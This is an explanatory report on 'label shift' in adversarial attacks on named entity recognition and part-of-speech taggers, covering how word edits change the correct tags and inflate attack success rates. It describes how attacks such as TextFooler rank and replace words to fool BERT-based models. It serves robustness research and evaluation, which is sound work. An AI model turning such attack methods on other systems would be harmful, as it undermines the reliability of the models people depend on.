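# Label shift in adversarial attacks on sequence labelling: how edits change the correct tags and make examples invalid

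## Sequence labelling, adversarial examples and what label shift means

Label shift is a flaw in a common way of testing language models. A researcher changes a word or two in a sentence and checks whether the model still labels every word as expected. Sometimes the edit changes which labels are correct, but the test still uses the old ones and counts a right answer as a mistake. Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023) named the problem in *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference*.

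### Tags, spans and scores

Sequence labelling is the task of tagging every token in a sentence, including punctuation marks. Part-of-speech tagging, for example, sorts words into nouns, verbs and so on. Named entity recognition (NER) finds the names in a text and gives each a type, such as person, organisation or place. A name may be several words long, so the model must identify where it starts and ends as well as its type. An entity span is the unbroken run of words that makes up one name, and its first and last words are its boundary words. A context word is a word that isn't part of any name.

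The standard way to turn this search for spans into a word-by-word job is BIO tagging, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, a textbook chapter. B marks a word that begins an entity, I a word inside one, and O a word outside all entities. The B and I tags also carry the type, so a scheme with four entity types needs nine tags. Their example sentence looks like this:

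| Jane | Villanueva | of | United | Airlines | Holding | discussed | the | Chicago | route | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | O | O | B-LOC | O | O |

Gold tags are the tags that a trained annotator would give by following the dataset's guidelines. For part-of-speech tagging, researchers report accuracy, the share of words whose tag matches the gold tag. For NER, they count whole entities and report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the model's entities that are correct, recall is the share of gold entities that the model found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). An entity usually has to match a gold entity exactly to count as correct, as in the 2003 competition described in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003).

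Counting this way means one wrong tag can lower the score sharply. Suppose a model tags "Jane" as a person, gives "Villanueva" an O, and gets everything else right. Ten of its eleven tags (91%) are correct. But only two of its three entities match the three in the gold tags, so precision, recall and F1 are all 67%. The scores would be the same if the model were right and the gold tag were wrong.

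### How a word-level attack works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model that handled the original correctly now fails. The attacked model is called the victim model. Most attacks on text change individual words or characters, according to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021). *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks, splits each attack into four parts: a goal function that determines whether the attack has succeeded, a transformation that generates possible edits, constraints that rule out unsuitable edits, and a search method that selects what to try next.

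TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is a good example of an attack on sentence classifiers. It needs only the victim model's predictions and confidence scores. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the model's confidence in the right label falls, then removes function words such as "the" from the ranking. For the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, which are the words whose vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) lie closest to the original's. It discards candidates that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning.

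The attack then queries the victim model with each remaining candidate. If any candidates change the prediction, the attack keeps the one with the highest similarity score and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that lowers the victim's confidence most and moves to the next word in the ranking. In 2019 tests on short film reviews, this routine cut the accuracy of BERT, the language model behind most of the taggers in this literature, from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about 17% of the words.

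One of its examples, which Morris and colleagues reprint, changes "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor". A BERT-based classifier rated the original as positive with 99% confidence and the edited phrase as negative with 100% confidence. The edited phrase is still clearly positive, so this is a real error by the model.

### The assumption that the label survives

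That verdict depended on a human reader, which the algorithm doesn't have. Jin and colleagues set two formal conditions for a valid adversarial example: the edited sentence must change the model's prediction, and its similarity score with the original must be above a threshold. Neither condition involves the correct label of the edited sentence. They do say that human judgements of the label should stay the same, and they asked people to classify a sample of the edited sentences. But during the attack, the algorithm has to use similarity as a proxy for an unchanged label.

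Tagging attacks took from sentence classification the assumption that an edit preserves the label if it preserves the meaning. This assumption is so common that Roth and colleagues build it into their notation, which gives the edited text the original's true label. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, state it explicitly and add that it can fail. They also point out that it conflates preserving a sentence's meaning with preserving its label, when an edit can do either without the other.

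In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) had already argued, for machine translation, that an edit exposes a weakness only if the expected output should stay the same. Without that condition, they observe, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid attack on "he's very adversarial", and a system would be penalised for translating the edited sentence correctly.

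For sentence classification, the assumption is often good enough because the label describes the whole sentence rather than any single word. The phrase about the spotless performance stays positive if an edit replaces "actor" with "performer", or even with "dog", which is a terrible synonym. Even a careless edit can leave the label correct, provided it doesn't change the few words that carry the sentiment.

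In sequence labelling, every word has its own tag. When an attack replaces a word, it removes what that word's tag primarily depended on, and the correct tags of neighbouring words may change too. A single wrong tag makes the labelling carried over from the original sentence incorrect. English test sentences in OntoNotes, a widely used NER dataset, average about 24 tokens. If each tag independently had a 99% chance of remaining correct after an edit, all 24 would remain correct only 79% of the time. Independence is unrealistic because the risk is concentrated at and around the edited word, but the calculation shows how a small risk per tag becomes a large one per sentence.

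The usual filters do little to prevent label shift. Words with nearby vectors are often related but not synonymous, as in Roth and colleagues' example of "east" and "west". TextFooler reduces this problem by using vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together, but it doesn't check entity types. A similarity score for the whole sentence is a crude way to tell whether one word in it is still the name of a place.

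As early as 2020, *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, which deals with part-of-speech tagging and grammatical parsing, called the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input the biggest challenge in building an attack on such models. The obvious first step for NER was still to reuse existing attacks, and Simoncini and Spanakis (2021), in *SeqAttack*, studied how well attacks on text classifiers work on NER.

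### Label shift, formally

Let x be the original sentence and x′ the edited one. Let g(x) be the gold tags of a sentence and f(x) the tags that the victim model gives it. The attack also needs a rule c that copies the original's gold tags onto the edited sentence. When one word replaces another, c leaves every tag in its place. When the attack inserts a word, c has to supply a tag for it, for instance O. The result, c(g(x)), is the carried-over tags. Three conditions then need keeping apart:

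- The attack reports a success when f(x′) ≠ c(g(x)).
- The edited sentence is a valid adversarial example when f(x′) ≠ g(x′).
- Label shift has occurred when g(x′) ≠ c(g(x)).

Some attacks compare the new prediction with the model's earlier prediction instead of the gold tags. The two comparisons are equivalent if the model tagged the original correctly.

Without label shift, the carried-over tags are the gold tags of the edited sentence, and the attack's test is exactly the test for validity. With label shift the two come apart, and there are three possible outcomes:

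| Model's tags for the edited sentence | Attack reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Match the new gold tags | Success | The model was right, so the example is invalid |
| Match the carried-over tags | Failure | The model was wrong, and the attack missed it |
| Match neither | Success | The model was wrong, but so are the expected tags |

The standard illustration comes from the paper that coined the term. The original reads "Ceremony for the 2000 Sydney Paralympics", and the annotation marks "Sydney" as a geopolitical entity, the type for cities and countries. The attack turns this into "Tournament for the 2000 soccer Paralympics". The swap of "Ceremony" for "Tournament" is harmless, since both are context words and both take an O. The other swap is not. The carried-over tags still require a geopolitical entity in the fifth position, where the word is now "soccer". A model that gives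 "soccer" an O has done its job, and the attack records an error. The only way to satisfy the attack's test is to call soccer a place. (Tags can also shift the other way, when an edit creates a name where there was none.)

*Breaking BERT* (2021) presents an attack on NER that counts as successful when the target entity loses its correct label. In one example, "The Republic of China bought flowers" becomes "The Republic of China purchased flowers". The gold tags stay the same, but the model now finds only "China". The paper classes this as a partial success because the model still finds part of the entity. The edited sentence is a valid adversarial example by the definitions above, and exact matching counts the whole entity as missed.

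Yang, Wu and Zhao (2024), in the conference version of their paper, treat any example with label shift as invalid. This report defines invalid examples more narrowly. If the model had tagged "soccer" as a person, it would have been wrong by any standard, and the edited sentence would be a valid adversarial example even though its expected tags are useless. The distinction matters when counting a model's errors, because discarding every shifted example would discard some real mistakes.

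The gold tags that g assigns depend on the annotation guidelines as well as the sentence. The rules for the 2003 competition put named events such as "1000 Lakes Rally" in a miscellaneous category, and where one name sits inside another, the annotators usually tagged only the larger one. Someone following those rules might well tag "Sydney Paralympics" as a single event, with no separate place in it. "Soccer" would still not be a place, but the list of tags that changed would be different. Even with fixed guidelines, annotators make mistakes and disagree. Jurafsky and Martin put human accuracy at English part-of-speech tagging at about 97%. The idea of an edited sentence's gold tags is therefore clear, but some of the tags are uncertain, which makes any measured rate of label shift somewhat uncertain too.

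### Two other meanings of the term

The name is unfortunate because "label shift" already had another meaning in machine learning. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use it for a change in how common each class is between the training data and the data a model is later used on. In their example, a hospital trains a model in August to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have it. In January the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray, so p(y) has changed while p(x|y) has not. The NER equivalent would be training a tagger on business news, which mentions many companies, and then running it on sports reports, which mention many people. This changes how common each entity type is without changing the correct tags for any individual sentence.

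*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers test language models on unfamiliar data, uses "label shift" differently. It applies the term when the same input gets a different label in another dataset or task, so that p(y|x) changes while p(x) does not. Other authors call this concept shift. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software but praise in a review of mascara.

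Both of these describe whole datasets. Label shift in the adversarial sense concerns one sentence and its edited copy, and the tagging standard does not change. "Soccer" was not a place before the attack or after it. The attack changed the sentence but kept the original tags.

The senses of label shift overlap in one respect. If edited sentences are given their correct gold tags, the result is what Hupkes and colleagues call covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the mapping from inputs to labels does not. If the sentences keep their original tags instead, the mapping also changes wherever those tags are wrong. A model trained on both sets will then learn from the original data that "soccer" is an ordinary word and from the edited data that it is a place.

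## How a small edit changes the correct tags

An attack can make the carried-over tags wrong by editing a name, editing the words around it, or just changing the number of words in the sentence. We can illustrate most of the ways this happens with the four entity types in CoNLL-2003, the dataset from the 2003 competition: person (PER), organisation (ORG), location (LOC) and miscellaneous (MISC).

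### Replacing a word

Replacing "Sydney" with "soccer" removed a name, so the word's gold tag became O. A replacement can also swap one type of name for another. In the textbook sentence about Jane Villanueva and the Chicago route, replacing "Chicago" with "Boeing" changes the tag from B-LOC to B-ORG. In a longer name, a replacement can also move the boundary. "United Airlines Holding" is one organisation, tagged B-ORG, I-ORG and I-ORG. If "management" replaces "Holding", the organisation is just "United Airlines" and the third word should be tagged O.

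Names are especially exposed to this because they have hardly any synonyms. The best an attack can find for "Chicago" is another city.

An edit can also do the reverse and turn an ordinary word into a name. Yang and colleagues give a Chinese example, 为了促进世界和平与发展的崇高事业, which means roughly "for the noble cause of promoting world peace and development". Chinese taggers typically label single characters, and both characters of 世界 ("world") get an O. An attack changed the second one to produce 世贸, the short name of the World Trade Organization, so the correct tags for the pair became B-ORG and I-ORG. The attack replaced only one of 17 characters, counting the full stop, but it also changed the correct tag of the unedited 世.

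Simoncini and Spanakis guard against some of this in two of their attacks by not allowing a word in a name to be replaced or a name such as "Amsterdam" to be used as the replacement. But a check on the replacement alone would miss the Chinese example, because 贸 by itself means "trade" and becomes part of a name only next to 世.

### Inserting a word

An insertion can lengthen a name, split it or create a new one. Attacks usually give the inserted word an O, as Simoncini and Spanakis do in their version of CLARE, an attack that uses a language model to propose replacements and insertions. Suppose the original sentence is "She lives in York." and the attack inserts "New":

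| | She | lives | in | New | York | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried-over tags | O | O | O | O | B-LOC | O |
| Gold tags | O | O | O | B-LOC | I-LOC | O |

Two tags are wrong, and under exact matching a model that finds "New York" gets no credit for it.

When a word is inserted inside a name, Simoncini and Spanakis adjust the B and I tags on either side. This gives the correct tags when "Paul Fischer" becomes "Paul or Fischer", which is two names with an O between them. But "Paul Michael Fischer" is still one person, with the gold tags B-PER, I-PER and I-PER, and the adjusted tags mark two people separated by an ordinary word. No fixed rule can get both cases right without considering the inserted word.

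Inserting a single adjective can create an entity. Adding "Czech" to "The bank raised rates" does so under one widely used revision of the CoNLL-2003 tags. *Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a study of why annotators disagree about names, reports that this revision tags "Czech" in "Czech politics" as MISC. An attack that inserts adjectives without updating the tags would leave the new entity unlabelled.

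### Editing the context of a name

A name can change type while the name itself stays the same. Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, describe a sentence in which "Wilson" is an organisation, and the word "rackets" is the main clue that it means the sports brand. Replace "rackets" with "guidance" and "Wilson" becomes a person, so its gold tag goes from B-ORG to B-PER. (The example is less clear-cut than it looks. Companies issue guidance too, in the sense of earnings forecasts, and an annotator who read the sentence that way would keep the ORG.)

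Chen and colleagues edit the context words that carry the most information about a name, because those edits fool the model most often. TextFooler ranks words by their effect on the model's confidence for much the same reason. But if a model has learned its task well, the words that most affect its prediction are largely the words that most affect the correct tag. Choosing the most damaging edits therefore makes label shift more likely. Restricting replacements to true synonyms reduces the risk.

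Part-of-speech tags can change in the same way. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) describes the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English that supplied a standard set of part-of-speech tags. One of its examples is a joke by Katharine Hepburn: "Grant can be outspoken—but not by anyone I know". Without the second half, "outspoken" is an adjective (JJ). The words "by anyone", which come a few words later, make it the past participle (VBN) of a verb, "to outspeak".

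### Typos

Some attacks edit characters rather than words. DeepWordBug, which Simoncini and Spanakis adapted for NER, swaps two adjacent characters or substitutes, deletes or inserts one. One version is allowed to make these edits inside names.

An edit's effect on the tags depends on the word it produces. Changing "Iran" to "Iraq" names a different country but leaves the tag as B-LOC. Adding one letter to "Rome never sleeps" gives "Romeo never sleeps", which changes the tag from B-LOC to B-PER. Swapping two letters in "Paris won again" gives "Pairs won again", which appears to contain no name.

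An annotator might still recognise "Pairs" as a misspelling of "Paris" and tag it as a name. Part-of-speech tagging has explicit rules about this, but they conflict. *Typos and Other Errors in Underlying Text* gives the rules for Universal Dependencies, a project that maintains a shared annotation scheme for many languages. Under these rules, "kats" in "I have two kats" is still a noun. If someone writes "too" for "two", annotators should go by what the writer meant, which the page says isn't always obvious. Santorini (1990), in *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines For The Penn Treebank Project*, tells annotators the opposite: they should tag the incorrect word as it stands rather than the word that should have been there. An attack that changes "two" to "too" therefore changes the correct tag from number (CD) to adverb (RB) under the Penn Treebank's rules, but the word stays a number under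 Universal Dependencies.

A rule based on intention is also hard to apply to an adversarial example such as "Pairs won again", which nobody meant to write. An annotator who sees only the edited sentence has to guess the original, and guessing gets harder the more the typo resembles a real word.

### Paraphrases and changes of length

A paraphrase that keeps a sentence's meaning can still change its correct tags. In the CoNLL-2003 revision that Peng and colleagues describe, "German-born" is a single MISC entity. Changing "a German-born striker" to "a striker born in Germany" removes the MISC entity and makes B-LOC the correct tag for "Germany".

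An edit can also move a name, and the name's tag has to move with it. Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, ran English test sentences through an online paraphrasing tool. In one, the mining company Bre-X moved from the middle of the sentence ("have been estimated by Bre-X") to the first word ("Bre-X estimates that"). The B-ORG tag was moved correctly, so the tagger made a real error when it no longer found "Bre-X".

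Matching words this way fails when the tool rewrites the name itself, for instance from "United States" to "U.S.". Srinivasan and Vajjala discarded sentences whose names they could not match automatically. They started with about 500 sentences per dataset and ended up with 399, 373 and 378.

Simoncini and Spanakis were more permissive, keeping any paraphrase in which at least one name survived. They copied the old tags onto the surviving names and tagged everything else O, so "U.S." gets an O if the original had "United States". If a paraphrase of the Villanueva sentence mentions "Villanueva" a second time without "Jane", copying gives the word its old I-PER, although it now begins a name and should get B-PER. Their test for success ignores flips between B and I of the same type, so this error doesn't affect the result. Common words that appear in names are harder to handle. In "The Republic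 of China bought flowers", the word "of" is part of a name. In the paraphrase "The purchase of flowers by the Republic of China", only the second "of" is, but copying tags word by word gives both the same tag.

Copying tags by position fails when an edit changes the sentence's length. In an example from *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, the sentence generator turns "Stocks kept falling." into "But stocks went falling."

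| | But | stocks | went | falling | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tags, copied by position | NNS | VBD | VBG | . | (none) |
| Gold tags | CC | NNS | VBD | VBG | . |

Every tag is wrong, although "stocks" is a plural noun (NNS) in both sentences. The paper estimates the new tags differently. A stray space has a similar effect. Under the Universal Dependencies rules, "spel ling" counts as two tokens. The first gets the tag of the whole word and the second gets X, the tag for words that fit no other category.

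Better alignment can fix many of these errors, because the correct tag exists somewhere in the original and only needs to move to the right word. It can't fix "Wilson" or 世贸, where the tags are already in the right place but the edit has changed which tags are correct.

### The same edit under different tag schemes

The best-known example for grammatical tasks comes from the same paper. Its authors compare "I am a writer" with "I fire a writer". The parse (the analysis of how the words depend on one another) clearly changes, since "a writer" describes the speaker in one sentence and is the object of the verb in the other. Whether the part-of-speech tags change is less obvious. "I", "a" and "writer" keep theirs, so everything depends on the verb:

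| Scheme | "am" | "fire" | Label shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | VBP | VBP | No |
| Brown Corpus | BEM | VB | Yes |
| Universal Dependencies, version 1 | VERB | VERB | No |
| Universal Dependencies, current | AUX | VERB | Yes |

As Marcus explains, the Penn Treebank gives "am" the same tag as any other present-tense verb that isn't in the third person singular. The older Brown Corpus has a tag just for "am". Universal Dependencies' *AUX* now classes "be" as an auxiliary even in sentences like "We are magicians", where there is no other verb. An archived version reserved the AUX tag for genuine auxiliary uses. In the main English treebank of that period, "be" is tagged VERB 6,479 times and AUX 2,882 times.

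The paper's part-of-speech experiments used the Penn Treebank, so by those rules its example involves no label shift in the tags, but the ungrammatical variant does. The example begins with a change from "am" to "fires". Under Santorini's instruction to tag the word as it stands, the correct tag changes from VBP to VBZ, the tag for third person singular.

An edit can also change the correct Penn Treebank tag while leaving the Brown Corpus tag the same. When "of" is inserted into "both the boys" to give "both of the boys", the Brown Corpus still tags "both" as ABX. The Penn Treebank tags words by their function where it can, so "both" changes from predeterminer (PDT) to plural noun (NNS). Special tags for particular words make a scheme sensitive to replacements, while reliance on grammatical function makes it sensitive to changes in context, so the Penn Treebank can't be assumed to be safer.

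NER guidelines differ in the same way. In the sports line "LA Clippers at New York", Peng and colleagues treat the away team as an organisation and the home team as a location. In a cricket score that Srinivasan and Vajjala reprint, "Victoria" follows "v" and is an organisation. If an attack changed "at" to "v" in the basketball line, the correct tag for "New York" would plausibly change from B-LOC to B-ORG. The later revision of CoNLL-2003 made the rules less dependent on context, for example by always tagging national sports teams as organisations. If the same rule covered city teams, changing "at" to "v" would not change the tags.

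### Why sentence similarity misses the shift

The similarity filters in many attacks score the whole sentence, while the shift usually sits in one or two words.

A toy model shows how little replacing one word can lower sentence similarity. Suppose a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, each of length 1, and the vectors of different words are at right angles, as if the words had nothing in common. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two sentence vectors. If an attack replaces one of n words with an unrelated word, the other n − 1 still match, so the similarity is (n − 1)/n. That is 0.96 for an average OntoNotes sentence of 24 tokens and 0.98 for an average sentence of 47 tokens in MSRA, a Chinese news dataset. Simoncini and Spanakis set a threshold of 0.4 for one of their attacks. In the toy model, an attack could replace 14 of 24 words with unrelated ones and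 stay above that threshold, although a separate limit on the share of changed words would stop the attack earlier.

Real similarity models are less crude than this and take context into account, but their scores are still high. Yang and colleagues ran CLARE on four datasets and found average similarities between 94.9 and 96.3 out of 100. These averages are not evidence that the correct tags stayed the same.

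A stricter similarity threshold wouldn't fix the problem. In the toy model, replacing "rackets" lowers similarity exactly as much as replacing any other word, so a threshold high enough to block that edit would block harmless ones too. It would also block useful edits. Srinivasan and Vajjala change "Syria" to "Hyderabad" in a sentence about a football match, which alters the meaning a good deal, but by their account the correct tag is still LOC.

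Comparing only the replaced word with its replacement is a better idea, and it would probably catch "rackets" and "guidance". But "Germany" is a location and "German" is MISC, even though the two words are very close in meaning. Even a perfect measure of meaning would not reliably detect a change in the correct tags. The two descriptions of the German-born striker mean the same thing but need different tags, while "I am a writer" and "I fire a writer" have identical Penn Treebank tags despite their very different meanings.

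### Names that annotators disagree about

Some sentences have no single correct set of tags even before they are edited. Peng and colleagues compared four expert versions of the CoNLL-2003 test set and also asked 27 students to tag difficult names, keeping the 14 whose answers were reliable enough. The students split over whether "William Hill" meant the businessman or the betting company he founded, and over whether "God" is a person or MISC. The expert versions also raise a question about spans, since "Spanish Super Cup" could be one entity or two ("Spanish" and "Super Cup").

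Changes in the guidelines caused most of the disagreement between the expert versions. They accounted for 80% of the differences in a sample of 200 disputed entities from the original test set and its latest revision, while annotators' mistakes accounted for 10.5% and real ambiguity in the text for 9.5%. These shares are somewhat uncertain, since two assessors who classified 50 cases independently agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In a newer Bavarian dataset, where two people had worked independently and nobody had yet reconciled their tags, mistakes accounted for 67% of the differences.

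In the latest revision, 2.34% of the entities remain ambiguous. With about 1.7 entities per test sentence, that is roughly one ambiguous entity in every 26 sentences. The share is probably higher among successful attacks, because attacks succeed most easily where the model's confidence was already low, and it is likely to be low for names that human annotators disagree on.

In two of Srinivasan and Vajjala's examples, a small edit changed the tagger's answer. The first is "Indianapolis closes with games at Kansas City and Cincinnati", where "Indianapolis" is annotated as a location. Replacing "closes" with "begins" switched the tagger's answer from location to organisation. In the second, a cricket score, changing the final punctuation mark switched its answer for "Victoria" from organisation to location. Srinivasan and Vajjala concede that the original labels are arguable, but object that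 such edits shouldn't change the answer. They are right that the tagger is inconsistent, but inconsistent answers aren't necessarily wrong. If both types are acceptable for "Indianapolis", the tagger gave an acceptable answer both times, and the edited sentence is not a valid adversarial example.

Disagreement between annotators also makes label shift harder to detect. If one annotator tags the original sentence and another tags the edited copy, their tags may differ because the edit changed the correct answer or because the two would have disagreed about the original. To tell which, the same people have to tag both versions, preferably without knowing which is which. For a name like "William Hill", it makes more sense to compare how the votes divide before and after the edit. If nine of 14 annotators choose organisation before the edit and eight do so afterwards, the edit has probably changed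 nothing. If the count falls from nine to one, the correct tag has shifted, even though a few annotators would have chosen the new tag for the original too.

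## What invalid examples do to attack scores and to retraining

An attack success rate is meant to measure how often a tagger fails on slightly edited text. When an edit can change the correct tags, the rate also depends on how often the attack changes them and how often the tagger predicts the new tags. Researchers often then retrain the tagger on the same edited sentences, labelled with the original sentences' tags.

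### Four outcomes

A false success is a reported success in which the tagger was right, as when it tags Wilson as a person after "guidance" has replaced "rackets". A hidden error is a reported failure in which the tagger was wrong, as when it still tags Wilson as an organisation. If it tags Wilson as a location, it is wrong under both the original tags and the correct tags for the edited sentence. The attack is meant to produce a real error on a sentence whose correct tags did not change, such as "The Republic of China purchased flowers".

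To see how these outcomes affect a score, suppose an attack targets 100 sentences and reports 60 successes. Annotators retag the edited sentences and find that the correct tags changed in 18 of the 60, and that the tagger was right on 12 of those 18. They also find that the tagger made errors in five of the 40 reported failures.

| Outcome | Did the correct tags change? | Attack reports | Sentences |
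|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | No | Success | 42 |
| False success | Yes | Success | 12 |
| Wrong by both standards | Yes | Success | 6 |
| Hidden error | Yes | Failure | 5 |
| No error | No | Failure | 35 |

The tagger was wrong on 48 of the 60 reported successes and on five of the failures, 53 errors in total. Every failure with shifted tags is a hidden error, because the tagger matched the original tags, which are no longer correct.

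The score of 60% is only seven points too high because it counts 12 invalid successes but misses the hidden errors, and these two mistakes partly cancel. With 12 hidden errors the score would be exactly right, even though a fifth of the reported successes would still be invalid. Yang and colleagues remark that the real success rates of older attacks should be lower than the reported ones because of label shift. This holds for the attack here, which has 48 real successes. But the tagger isn't necessarily more robust than it looks, since with 20 hidden errors it would have made 68 mistakes.

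Even the figure of 53 covers only sentences with a known error. Most attacks stop at the first success, so a false success may end the search before it reaches a real error in the same sentence. Finding hidden errors takes a lot of work, because a failed attack may have tried dozens of edits and someone would have to retag every edited sentence.

Diochnos and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, use separate names for these ways of counting. The "error region" definition, which is the test for a valid adversarial example, compares the model's answer on the edited input with that input's correct label. The "corrupted instance" definition compares it with the original's correct label, and the "prediction change" definition compares it with the model's answer on the original. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the error-region version usually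 can't be measured, because nobody has labelled the edited inputs, and uses the corrupted-instance version instead.

When Yang and colleagues adapted two older attacks to NER for comparison, they counted any change in the tagger's predictions as a success. This rule can produce a false success even without label shift. If a tagger mislabels the original sentence and a harmless edit leads it to the correct tags, its predictions have changed, so the attack counts as a success.

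### Why the search favours shifted sentences

Label shift can be rare among possible edits but common among successful attacks, because the search keeps any edit that makes the tagger's output differ from the expected tags. Against a good tagger, the easiest way to do that is with an edit that changes the correct tags.

Let s be the share of candidate edits that shift the correct tags, a the share of those on which the tagger gives the new correct tags, and e its error rate on the other candidates. Then the share of successes that are false is

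sa / (sa + (1 − s)e).

Suppose edits change the correct tags in 5% of candidates. The tagger predicts the new correct tags for 90% of these, each of which counts as a false success, and it makes real errors on 5% of the other candidates. False successes then make up 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49%, of all counted successes. If the tagger errs on only 1% of the other candidates, the false share rises to about 83%.

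The measure therefore gets worse as the tagger improves. False successes become no more frequent, but they make up a larger share of all successes because the tagger makes fewer real errors. Every success against a perfect tagger is false. The last column of the table below assumes that the attack tries ten independent candidates per sentence.

| Follows the new truth | Errs on unshifted candidates | False share of successes | Attack success rate |
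|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 49% | 62% |
| 90% | 1% | 83% | 43% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The tagger in the last row makes no mistakes, but the attack is still scored as successful on 40% of sentences. TextFooler may collect up to 50 near-synonyms for a single word, and with that many candidates per sentence, the figure would be 92%. Trying more candidates therefore raises the score even if the tagger has no weaknesses.

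This calculation rests on strong assumptions. It treats every successful candidate as equally likely to be chosen, whereas real attacks favour some candidates, such as those with the highest similarity score. It treats candidates as independent, although shifts probably cluster in sentences with many names. It also assumes that when the tagger fails to predict the new correct tags, it predicts the old ones. This last assumption matters little, because if half of those predictions match neither set of tags, 49% only falls to 47%. The share of shifted candidates matters much more. If it is 1% instead of 5%, the false shares fall from 49% and 83% to 15% and 48%. The inputs are invented, so none of these percentages is an estimate for a real attack.

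Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, measured a similar effect in ordinary NER testing, where nobody edits the sentences and the wrong tags come from annotators' mistakes. They trained a strong tagger on the original CoNLL-2003 data and sampled 100 of its apparent errors. In 47% of them, the tagger was right and the annotation was wrong. Yet their corrections changed only 9.4% of the labels in the test set. Wrong labels made up so much of the sample because the tagger, with an F1 of about 94%, made few real errors. When they repeated the test on their corrected dataset, the share fell to 6%. They judged the errors themselves, using their own guidelines, which they concede is not ideal.

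The same thing happens with newer models. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined 15 older benchmarks on which leading language models already scored highly. On most of them, more than half of the apparent failures came from faulty questions or answers, though some failures were real. To save work, the researchers inspected only questions that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They acknowledge that this misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the benchmark's answer. Checking only an attack's reported successes likewise misses every hidden error, where the model's prediction matches a tag that is no longer correct.

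### Hidden errors and excessive invariance

Research on images has studied hidden errors as "excessive invariance", where a model keeps its answer even though the correct answer has changed. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that neural networks are too sensitive to changes that don't matter for the task and not sensitive enough to changes that do.

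Making a model robust against the first kind of change can make the second problem worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They looked for small changes that make people read a different digit, such as changing 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. An algorithm generated 100 images within a limit on how much any pixel could change, one author made others by hand, and 40 people labelled the results.

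One of the models they tested was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label on at least 87% of test images, whatever change was made within the limit. On the 100 generated images, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On 50 handmade images, they matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed a wrong answer for many of these images. Scoring the attack against the original labels would have given 96% accuracy and made the model look robust.

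An ordinary model with no defences did better. On the generated images that people now read as a different digit, it agreed with them 51% of the time, compared with between 8% and 27% for five robust models. (Some of those had been designed for other kinds of change.)

Robust training teaches a model to give the same answer to everything within a certain distance of an example. If the nearest edit that changes the label is closer than some harmless edit, no distance works, because any distance large enough to protect against the harmless edit also trains the model to keep the old label when it should change.

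A perfect measure of distance would solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the original task. If a measure always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone could classify a new input by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Similarly, a filter for tagging attacks that blocked every label shift and allowed every harmless edit would itself be a tagger. To find out whether an unfamiliar word names a place, one could replace "Sydney" with it in a sentence and see whether the filter rejected the edit.

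Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in text. They call a model fickle if it changes its answer when it shouldn't and obstinate if it keeps its answer when it should change. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. To test for obstinacy, they replaced a single word with its antonym and counted a success if the model's answer stayed the same. Their results for BERT were:

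| Training method | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37% | 57% |
| A2T (adversarial training) | 22% | 57% |
| SAFER (random synonym swaps) | 11% | 63% |
| Balanced (synonyms and antonyms) | 26% | 34% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made the model more obstinate. A2T reduced fickleness without increasing obstinacy, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, at least for modest gains. The antonym attack assumes that the correct answer has changed, which is the opposite flaw to label shift. Chen, Ji and Evans admit that this assumption sometimes fails. If a sentence says that the weather is great and we should go out, it still recommends going out after "great" is changed to "bad".

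Taggers have a weakness called name regularity bias, which means they rely on the name and ignore the context. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar et al., 2021) gives the example of "Gonzales", which a tagger labels as a person in a sentence where it is clearly a city. *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (2022) gives another example, "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", where a tagger may still label "Obama" as a person.

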